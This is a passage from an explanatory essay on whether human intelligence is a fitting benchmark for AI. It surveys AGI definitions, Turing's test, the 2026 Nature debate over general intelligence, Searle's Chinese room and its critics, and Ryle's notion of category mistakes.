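# Human Intelligence as a Benchmark for Artificial Intelligence, and the Category-Mistake Objection

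## What is being compared when a machine is called as intelligent as a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that require thought when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter, proving a theorem or holding a conversation. Researchers have measured these systems against people from the start. The phrases "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly, AI with a human breadth of ability) now appear in company charters, commercial contracts and forecasts of how AI might affect the world.

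Critics object to comparing machine and human intelligence for different reasons. The philosopher John Searle denied that computers are intelligent in the sense that people are. Some writers call the comparison a category mistake, meaning that it describes machines with words that make literal sense only for another kind of thing. Others grant that machines can be intelligent but doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or that reaching human levels of understanding and creativity matters for risk. Weighing these objections requires careful wording because "as intelligent as a person" can express at least five claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

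### Five claims about a chess program

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov at chess. The result was evidence of a capability, which is something a system can reliably do, regardless of how it works or whether it understands anything.

Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov was not evidence of breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. As plex (2022) points out on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, Kasparov would have beaten Deep Blue in almost any other domain. Breadth does not imply strength either. The entry *general intelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong raises the possibility of a mind that is highly general and still weaker than ours. "General" and "about as good as a human" are therefore separate descriptions, even though people use "AGI" for both.

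Understanding is a grasp of what words, symbols or situations mean. Deep Blue could pick strong moves without any grasp that it was playing a game or had an opponent. Intentionality, as philosophers use the term, is a mental state's property of being about something, and has nothing to do with acting on purpose. Kasparov's worry was about his king, but it is a further question whether a number in Deep Blue's memory was about a king or its engineers merely read it that way. Consciousness is having any experience at all, such as the sinking feeling of seeing a lost position. Some of these may depend on others, and it is still disputed whether enough capability adds up to understanding, but settling these questions takes an argument beyond the score of the match.

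These distinctions are harder to keep in view with a chatbot because it talks. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) judge that most chatbots have roughly the linguistic competence of humans, but that the extent of their understanding is unclear. They attribute chatbots' current limitations to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. So they rate chatbots as close to human in language without concluding the same about understanding or awareness.

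### Human-level and human-like

A system is human-level on a stated set of tasks if its results match people's, whatever method it uses. It is human-like if it uses processes similar to people's or makes similar errors.

In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions and often reached the same classification. According to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when evidence was thin or mixed, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even where the input flagged the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi, who also worked on the study, and his co-authors take this difference as a sign that the models and the people used different underlying processes. The models would also have looked much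 less human-level if the comparison had scored confidence as well as the verdict.

A program can also make human-like errors without matching human ability. If it forgot to carry a digit in every other sum, for example, it would err as people do but add worse than most adults. Real systems have also become less human-like as developers replaced them. *CogGym* (2026), a project for comparing human and machine cognition on a large scale, cites a 2023 paper by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski which reported that human-like reasoning biases emerged in large language models (systems that learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word) and then disappeared in ChatGPT. It also cites a 2026 article whose title recommends making language models "less superhuman" in order to model human linguistic prediction. Extra capability can make a model less useful to a psychologist who wants a stand-in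 for human subjects.

### Four uses of a human benchmark

People also make the comparison for different purposes, one of which is to set a target. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and substantial sums have depended on the term. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Anyone setting such a target has to specify which humans they mean. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that the companies' definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over everybody, and that some discussions seem to mean humanity as a whole.

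People can also serve as a unit of measurement. The "Levels of AGI" scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform across a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to the reference article *Artificial general intelligence*, the threshold is 50% for "competent" and 100% for "superhuman". Measuring a system this way doesn't imply that it resembles a person, just as rating an engine in horsepower doesn't imply that it resembles a horse.

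Human intelligence is also treated as a ceiling, on the assumption that machines cannot pass us or that progress will stop somewhere near our level. This assumption is usually an unstated step in an argument from "machines do not really think" to "machines will not overtake us". It has been false for single tasks since the first pocket calculators, and the word "superintelligence" presupposes that it is false in general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in using that word for an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition does not establish whether anyone can build such an AI.

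Finally, researchers use the human mind as a model of how intelligence works, or at least of what parts it has. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and propose testing AI systems on them.

An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human thinking grows out of bodies, emotion and cooperation, none of which a language model has. If that is right, the human mind is a poor model for understanding a chatbot. But the percentile scale is unaffected, and a translator whose clients have switched to software still has reason to worry, even though the software has no body. Fletcher and Khan's question about which human is meant, by contrast,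 raises problems for using human intelligence as a target or unit, but hardly affects the claim that memory and reasoning are parts of any mind.

### Turing's substitution

The human standard owes much of its influence on the field to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but set it aside within a paragraph. He argued that if ordinary usage fixes what "machine" and "think" mean, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced it with a game.

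An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which of them is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he has a man take the woman's part, so that a computer competes with a man. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

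In Turing's test, typed messages hide looks and voice. Turing counted this as an advantage because it draws a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. The test has no scale of its own, since answers are judged by whether a person might have given them, not by how good they are. The machine passes if interrogators mistake it for a person as often as they mistake one person for another. Turing used human performance as the reference point because he had rejected the alternative, which was to define thinking and apply the definition directly to the machine.

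Turing recognized that the imitation game may be unfair to machines. He remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. To win, a machine has to hide what it can do. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the reply to the sum 34,957 plus 70,764 comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is 105,621, which is too small by a hundred. Turing also considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He conceded that this objection was "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. On his view, then, a machine that fails the game may still be able to think, though success is some evidence that it can.

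Machines have since far exceeded his forecast. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Erika Johnson of that university writes that this was much more often than they took actual humans for human. The result suggests that judges rely on cues of humanness, and that a system can supply those cues more consistently than people do.

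### What definitions of AGI take from people

OpenAI's charter compares machines with people by the paid jobs people do and how well they do them. This comparison doesn't require a theory of the mind, and a system could meet the standard while being nothing like us internally.

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological classification of human abilities. That theory draws on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. The definition has ten components, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision,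 hearing and speed. It leaves out bodily skill and does not require the combined expertise of all educated people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with both scoring zero on long-term memory storage.

Those figures date from October 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the choice of standard is still relevant and open to dispute. This definition uses people as both the target and the model, since its tests look for the particular abilities that psychologists find in people. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count some workarounds as "capability contortions", such as using a very long input window in place of lasting memory, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Someone who cares only about results could reply that getting the same result by a different method is no defect. Hendrycks and colleagues can also point to results, because the long window is inefficient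 and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If engineers solved those problems, the only remaining objection to the workaround would be that people don't work that way.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rely least on human intelligence as a benchmark. They collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the common features and turned these into a mathematical measure that applies to any machine. It measures, roughly, an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The underlying idea comes from people, but the measure needs no human score. It is also abstract, and Fletcher and Khan note that it leaves out the resource limits and institutions within which any real system has to work.

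### The dispute in Nature

These differences became public in February 2026, when *Nature* published a Comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Readers on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quote their starting point as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

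The Comment compares machines with an individual human, who makes mistakes and is ignorant of most things. In the university's account of the Comment, Johnson lists what it says general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of everything, a human way of working, or superiority to people. The Comment then sorts the evidence into tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation of the kind Turing's test examines. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. According to the Comment, the leading models had met all but the superhuman tier, which very few people meet. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it lacks breadth. The Comment also argues that we credit other people with intelligence based on what they do and say, and should treat machines the same way rather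 than looking inside them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who answered briefly in *Nature* and at length online, use a stricter definition: robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Legg and Hutter in support, along with *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote. They argue that good marks on known tests are not enough when small changes in the task can make performance collapse, and add that the models lacked persistent goals and struggled with long chains of reasoning. Tests can settle this dispute about capability, though the answer may differ from one year's models to the next. The other half of their reply concerns how the models reach their answers. Pigeons once learned to sort photographs by whether they had people in them, including photographs they had not seen before, yet nobody credits them with abstract reasoning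 for it. This half has less force on its own against Chen and his co-authors, because they had already said that intelligence need not work in the human way.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the symmetry between people and machines. We lack a full account of how human minds produce behaviour, he writes, but engineers built language models to predict text, and that known mechanism explains what the models do without reference to understanding. He would accept general intelligence only on evidence that the mechanism could not fully account for the behaviour. Taken literally, this standard would exclude every machine, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do. It would also exclude people if neuroscience could fully explain their behaviour. Bergen denies that we have a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

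On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin criticised the definition itself. He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could produce all the right outputs and have no intelligence. We call other people intelligent, he said, because we have good reason to think that they do something similar to what we do, in a similar way. Maudlin thus makes some likeness to humans part of the meaning of "intelligent", whereas the Comment had ruled this out. Another commenter, Daniel Story, found the Comment inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, even though controlling a body is one of the things that human minds do. The "almost" in the definition leaves some room for this, but the Comment itself chooses which human abilities to exclude.

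The underlying disagreement is about whether right answers are ever enough. The Comment says that to have a model of the world, a system only needs to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A third commenter, Ali Hasan, replied that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room thought experiment and that the Comment does not address it. In the thought experiment, a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives all the right answers without understanding a word.

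## What did Searle say about calculators, cars and computers?

Searle devised the Chinese room in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. A program could do the same if Schank's team had given it general information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this position "strong AI" and set out to refute it. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

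Searle imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols purely by shape. Unknown to him, they call the batches a "script", a "story" and "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. To a reader outside, both sets of answers are equally good, yet Searle understands the English and none of the Chinese. He has done everything the computer does with the Chinese, and he argues that if this gave him no understanding, it gives the computer none either.

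### The car and the adding machine

Searle brought up his car and adding machine just after describing the Chinese room, in response to critics who had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He agreed, and said that he understood English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he needed only the clear cases, and these included clear cases of no understanding: "My car and my adding machine, on the other hand, understand nothing". People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, or that an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide. Searle wrote that we talk this way "by metaphor and analogy" because our tools are extensions of our own purposes, and that such talk doesn't prove the tools understand anything.

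This remark settles which sense of "understanding" is in dispute, but it doesn't argue that computers lack understanding. Searle thought there would be nothing worth discussing if Schank's computers understood stories only in the sense that an automatic door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell. He was disputing the bolder claim by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. The Chinese room argument has to show that a computer understands nothing, like a car, rather than understanding partially, as Searle understands German.

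John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and the philosopher Larry Hauser later argued that pocket calculators really do think. Searle responded to McCarthy by asserting, explicitly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and adding machines don't. He added that if most machines have beliefs, then having beliefs no longer distinguishes minds from anything else, and AI can't explain what is special about minds. It is reasonable to expect a theory of mind to make this distinction, but that leaves open where the line falls between a thermostat and a system that can discuss any story you give it.

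### The argument in premises

SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, lays out the formal argument, which comes to this:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
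4. Therefore running a program is not, by itself, enough for having a mind.

The notes treat the third premise as a logical truth, on the grounds that the same system of symbols can be interpreted in endless ways. The Chinese room is supposed to illustrate this premise, since the man has the whole program but doesn't know what the symbols mean.

Searle also argued that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Since running a program is not enough to cause a mind, he concluded that brains can't cause minds only by running one. In a June 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he drew a comparison with flight. Aeroplanes don't need feathers, but they must share birds' power to overcome gravity.

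The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. Searle said that a machine could obviously think, because we are such machines. He allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff. He also would not rule out in advance that the electrical properties of an actual computer might reproduce some of the brain's powers. When the biologist John Maynard Smith attributed to him the view that a computer could not be conscious because it has transistors instead of neurons, Searle rejected it in the 1990 letter. His claim was about what running a program guarantees, and it allows that a future computer might have a mind for some other reason.

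### Does the whole room understand?

Searle tried the example on several people in AI. Those at Berkeley told him that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about computing, made the same "systems reply" in a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books. He compared the man to a computer's central processing unit and added, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do".

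Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now hosts a second mind, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Almond (2009) put this to Searle in an interview, adding that the man might favour one political party if asked in English and another if asked in Chinese. Searle replied that the supposed Chinese speaker inside the man would have no more way of attaching meanings to the symbols than the man has. He had also argued in 1980 that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. The stomach, for example, also processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

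The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the reply its strongest form in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books in June 1982. He accused Searle of something like a category mistake about levels. A person can enjoy a pizza, but it would be silly to search for the part of the person that enjoys it. Dennett said that denying that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts does is the same error in the other direction. He also thought that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" hid how large the program would have to be. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would be more like a man with the Library of Congress and its staff than a man with some notes. Searle answered that he had never denied that wholes can have properties that their parts lack. He objected that the whole system, however large, has no more means than the man of getting from the symbols to what they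 stand for.

Dennett's point weakens the thought experiment. The man's ignorance of Chinese is evidence about the man, and memorizing the rule book doesn't make it evidence about everything going on inside him. Searle must then rely on his third premise, which the room was meant to support. But he can fairly object that the main reason given for thinking the system understands is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is what's in dispute.

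### A camera, legs and other people

Researchers at Yale replied that the problem with the room is its lack of contact with the world. They argued that a computer inside a robot with a television camera and motorized limbs, able to look around, walk and hammer nails, would have genuine understanding. Searle observed that in making this "robot reply" they had already conceded that thinking is more than handling symbols, because they had added causal connections with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he sends out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know that. He would still be matching shapes, and he concluded that the robot would have no mental states at all.

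Here too, Searle infers what the robot doesn't know from what the man doesn't know. Someone who thinks a symbol gets its meaning from its causal connections will say the robot's symbol for a hammer is about hammers, whether or not the man inside realizes it. If Searle is right, however, giving a chatbot a body would not make it understand as long as a program still did all the processing.

Searle admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person across a wide range of situations, we would find it "irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, and that it would be rational to do so until we learned more. But he thought we should drop the idea once we found out that a program accounted for the behaviour. He thought dogs and apes were different because we can't make sense of what they do without supposing that they have minds, and we can see that their bodies are like ours.

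Searle had already answered an earlier version of Chen and his co-authors' argument that we should judge machines as we judge other people. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know that they have them. He argued that we can't be attributing just a computation and its output if both can exist without the mental state. This reply works only if the Chinese room has already shown that both can exist without it.

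### Steam shovels, motorcycles and Deep Blue

In his later essays and letters, Searle often compared calculators with machines that do physical work. In April 1982 he reviewed *The Mind's I*, a collection edited by Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a calculator outperforming the best mathematician is no more significant or threatening than a steam shovel outperforming the best human digger. He expected programs to beat every human chess player soon and thought it odd that programmers were taking so long. In the 1990 letter he added, "Motorcycles can outrun any sprinter". He also granted that we should in principle be able to build computers that exceed people in many activities, since the brain is in many respects a fairly primitive device that evolved to cope with life as a hunter-gatherer.

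In his April 1999 review of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote, "Any pocket calculator can beat any human mathematician at arithmetic". A similar line about an automobile and a runner comes from a blogger, not Searle. It appears in *Computers won't be reading Plato any time soon, Part 2*, a post about that review.

Reporters had asked Searle whether Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov was a blow to human dignity. He thought it wasn't, just as the calculator isn't, and gave the credit to the engineers and programmers. He then imagined a steel robot that could carry a football so that no human could tackle it. Chess, like football, is shaped by what human beings can and can't do. A machine without our limits might win every time, but Searle thought its success would have no significance for how people play.

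These comparisons support different conclusions. In 1990 Searle argued that a machine's success does not by itself help us understand how people do the same thing. Maynard Smith agreed, adding only that it would be hard to convince him that a program that performed badly was relevant to psychology. The football robot example is about why people care who wins. The steam shovel remark is a stronger claim, that there is no threat at all. It is a poor example, because people who dug for a living had good reason to worry about steam shovels.

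To show how little Deep Blue had in common with Kasparov, Searle described how it picked a move. It examined 200 million positions a second, following moves and countermoves to a depth of about twelve. A scoring function, which according to IBM used about 8,000 factors, gave each final position a number. Losing its queen lowered the number and capturing the opponent's raised it. The machine used these numbers to score the earlier positions and chose the move that led to the highest score. Kasparov, by contrast, was looking at a board, planning a strategy and no doubt remembering earlier matches. In Searle's opinion, Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

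The review also has a chess version of the Chinese room. A man who doesn't know how to play chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols, and if the book is good enough, he wins. As in the original, the book contains only rules for handling symbols. Understanding chess requires knowing what the symbols stand for, which he can't learn by following the book. People outside will wrongly say that he understands chess. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess merely because it runs a chess program.

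Searle added that as far as the computer is concerned, its symbols could just as well represent baseball plays or dance steps. This is an overstatement, since hardly anything else would fit the whole pattern of legal moves in chess. But the example is still persuasive, because a machine's symbols could fit only chess without the machine knowing that it is playing a game. The blog post *Just FYI* relates that when IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, *The Wall Street Journal* published the same argument under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'".

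### Simulation and duplication

Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a computer simulation of a process with the process itself. He had written in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and asked why anyone would expect simulated understanding to understand anything. In 1999 he used the example of digestion, arguing that even a perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza.

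The 1982 review uses thirst as an example. Kidney secretions lead to the production of angiotensin, which acts on the hypothalamus and sets off a series of neuron firings that do much to cause thirst. A programmer could simulate the whole sequence and have the computer print "Boy, am I thirsty!" at the end. Strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant, so the same program could run on billions of old beer cans, powered by windmills, with cans banging together in place of neurons firing. Searle pointed out that on this theory the beer cans would have to be thirsty, which he found absurd.

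Searle also rejected the suggestion that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man in the room could run the same simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves to match the synapses, and Searle argued that neither the man, the pipes nor the two together would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation would copy the pattern of the firings but not their power to cause mental states.

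Dennett answered in the June 1982 exchange that computers don't always simulate, since a computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it. If a program could control all of a human body's activities exactly as a brain does, he could not see what further power the brain was supposed to have, or where that power's physical effects would show up. Searle replied that two systems can produce the same effects by different means, as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed.

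In his 1999 letter, Kurzweil said that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, and that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest a pizza. Searle thought "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous. His calculator is functionally equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers, but it does not produce the conscious thoughts he has while doing sums.

Whether simulating something produces the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated rainstorm gets no one wet, but a program that simulates a chess player can win actual games. *The Mind's I* frames the question as whether mentality is like milk or like a song. Simulating lactation produces no milk, but a song is the same song on any instrument. Searle thought the mind was a biological product, like milk. The slogan "simulation is not duplication" can't establish that he was right, because it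 is true of milk but not of songs. The milk example does show that a good simulation of understanding need not involve any understanding.

### Two senses of "intelligent"

Searle saw a deeper confusion behind this one. He called features of the world such as molecules, mountains and gravity observer-independent, because they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. He used the term observer-relative for things like money, marriage, governments and football games, which exist only because conscious beings treat certain things in certain ways. A dollar bill has features of both kinds, since its chemistry is observer-independent and its status as a dollar bill is observer-relative.

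In the 1999 review, Searle applied the distinction to intelligence. In the psychological, observer-independent sense, he is more intelligent than his dog, because he has mental processes the dog lacks and can use them to solve problems the dog can't. Wristwatches, calculators, computers and cars are "not candidates for intelligence" in that sense, since they have no mental life. In the observer-relative sense, it is "perfectly legitimate" to say that a chess machine has more intelligence than Kasparov, because it gets better results. Searle was content for people to call machines more intelligent than themselves if they knew which sense they meant, but he objected to their using "intelligence" as if it were a precise scientific term. He thought "simulated cognition" would have been a better name for the field.

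Searle made a parallel claim about computation in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, arguing that nothing is a digital computer by virtue of its physics alone. An electronic circuit switches between voltage levels, and somebody has to treat one level as 0 and another as 1. In his Chinese room argument, Searle had assumed that computers at least follow rules for symbols, but he now called that a mistake. He argued that the question of whether the brain is intrinsically a computer has no clear sense, because no physical fact about the brain could settle it.

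Critics replied that this argument proves too much. Searle himself said that on the standard definition the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. If every wall is a computer, calling a laptop a computer tells us very little. Maynard Smith objected that a computer can simulate digestion or the weather, but a digestive tract can't simulate the weather. Searle conceded that a tighter definition, based on the causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but he insisted that the symbols would still depend on an observer.

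In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston presses the objection using hearts and chairs as examples. If only the properties that physics describes are intrinsic, then being a pump is not intrinsic to a heart, yet hearts pump blood whether or not anyone treats them as pumps. Similarly, a chair is still a chair if nobody ever uses it. Searle's address does answer the point about hearts, because he counts pumping as a matter of fact, like photosynthesis, and contrasts it with being a symbol. Preston also reports that Searle denied that "observer-dependent" meant "arbitrary", since not every piece of circuitry will work as a logic gate.

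Preston accepts part of Searle's claim. The designers of a computer have to assign 0 and 1 to states of its circuits, and they could just as well have assigned them the other way round. Once they have chosen, whether the device is a computer and what it is computing are objective questions. He compares this with currency, where a past decision by someone at a central bank settles whether a piece of paper is money. This version is easier to defend than Searle's because it explains why computation differs from photosynthesis without making a calculator's arithmetic depend on what anybody now thinks of it.

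### What a machine's win shows

If Searle is right, Deep Blue's victory is no evidence that it understood chess, and a stronger program's victory would be no evidence of understanding either. In 1999 he granted Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, because he thought them irrelevant to whether machines have minds. He made no exception for neural networks, the kind of system that chatbots now use, since a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation they can. On this view, a chatbot's ability to pass for a person gives us no reason to think it understands what it writes.

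The argument also sets no limit on what machines can do. Searle told Almond that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life. It is therefore a mistake to cite him to support the claim that machines will never overtake people because they don't really think.

Deep Blue's win can be real even if it depends on interpretation. Searle described the machine as going through electrical processes "that we can interpret as" beating the champion. But he also classed football games and money as observer-relative, and people still lose matches and go bankrupt. Some of what computers do doesn't depend on interpretation at all. Searle counted the effect of a neural implant on a patient with Parkinson's disease as an observer-independent fact about the brain. When a program opens a valve in Dennett's refinery, the valve moves regardless of how anyone interprets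 the program's symbols.

Whether a machine is harmless is also a separate question. Dennett's examples of what programs really do included guiding nuclear missiles to their targets, and a missile does the same damage whether or not its guidance system understands what a city is. In a 2014 review of a book by Nick Bostrom, Searle reassured readers about superintelligent machines on the ground that they would have no real motives. That conclusion also requires the premise that only a machine with real motives could do us serious harm, which the Chinese room argument does not establish.

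## Is it a category mistake to describe people and machines in the same mental terms?

Searle said that calculators and cars were not even candidates for intelligence in the psychological sense. Some critics extend this to machines in general. They hold that "this machine is cleverer than most people" is a category mistake, like "Tuesday weighs more than a brick", rather than a false claim. If they are right, test results can't settle which is cleverer, because the question doesn't make sense.

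### The visitor who couldn't find the University

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), explained the idea of a category mistake with a story about a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge. His hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, scientific departments and offices. He then asks where the University is. His hosts have to explain that the University is the way all these are organized, not another institution alongside them. A child makes the same mistake if he watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and then asks when the division is coming.

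The foreigner and the child go wrong because they don't yet know how to use a word, but Ryle was more interested in people who use a word correctly every day and go wrong only when they theorize. If John Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will have to imagine an elusive man "who is everywhere yet nowhere". Ryle thought philosophers since Descartes had treated the mind this way. They pictured a person as a body that others can observe plus a mind that others can't, and thought hidden events in the mind caused intelligent behaviour. He called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and considered it one big category mistake.

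Ryle argued that if a hidden cause made behaviour intelligent, nobody could check for it in anyone else, so nobody could tell "the difference between a man and a Robot". But people could tell sensible remarks from foolish ones long before Descartes had a theory about it, he said, so they must have been going by something they could observe. Ryle was therefore accusing people who believed in a hidden mind of a category mistake, not people who compared humans with machines.

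### Category mistakes and plain falsehoods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts "The number two is blue" with "2 + 2 = 5". Both are wrong, but only the first is odd in the way that makes people say it doesn't make sense. Its negation, "The number two isn't blue", sounds just as odd, while "2 + 2 isn't 5" is plainly true.

Philosophers disagree about why category mistakes sound odd. Ryle and most of his contemporaries thought such sentences were meaningless. That makes it hard to explain how we understand someone who says she dreamt that the number two was green, or a critic who calls a poem pregnant. Some philosophers think the sentences are meaningful but neither true nor false. Others think they are so obviously false that nobody has a reason to say them. Another account compares them to "George stopped smoking", which presupposes that George used to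 smoke. Similarly, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour.

"My calculator doesn't think" sounds normal, and most people would call it true. Searle, too, meant his remark about his car and adding machine as a plain fact. So "My calculator thinks" looks more like an ordinary falsehood than a category mistake. A critic could reply that people sometimes use "not" to reject a word instead of a claim, as in "Jill is not happy, she is elated", and that "calculators don't think" rejects the word "think" in this way. That is possible, but the critic then has to show that "My calculator thinks" is something worse than false.

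Whether a sentence sounds odd can also depend on people's assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "The priest is pregnant" can sound like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but is unremarkable where churches ordain women. If "The computer is thinking" sounds less odd than it did in 1950, that may be because people's assumptions have changed.

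### Does Ryle's account let machines in?

Ryle's own account of intelligence removes one common reason for refusing to describe machines in mental terms. He argued that when we call people clever, careful or witty, we are describing how they act and what they are able to do, not hidden events behind their actions. According to *The Concept of Mind*, a boy who does sums aloud or on paper is thinking just as much as one who does them silently. A boy knows how to play chess if he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks the rules, even if he can't state the rules.

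The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports that many readers took Ryle to be proposing philosophical behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and tendencies to behave. On that reading, a machine that behaved in the right ways across enough situations would be intelligent. Looking inside it for a separate thing called understanding would be a category mistake, like seeing all the colleges and libraries of a university and then asking where the university is.

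But Ryle didn't think that right answers were enough to show intelligence. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone states the premises, but nobody calls the parrot logical. One boy may work out a multiplication while another, thinking about cricket, gives the same correct answer by rote. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle wouldn't call either of them intelligent, because they meet standards without applying any. An intelligent performer is ready to notice a slip, correct it and build on what worked, so each performance changes the next instead of repeating the last, as it would in a mere habit. *The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who makes tests as he goes and is teaching himself how to walk there.

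A pocket calculator fails this test, since it does its millionth sum exactly as it did its first. But the test doesn't exclude all machines, because observers can check whether a machine corrects its errors and improves. A chess program that adjusts its play after losing does some of what Ryle asked for. A language model can find and repair a mistake in its own proof, although it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation if nothing carries over. Ryle's account gives critics reasons to doubt that particular machines are intelligent, but it doesn't make it nonsense to ask whether they are.

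### Words for living things

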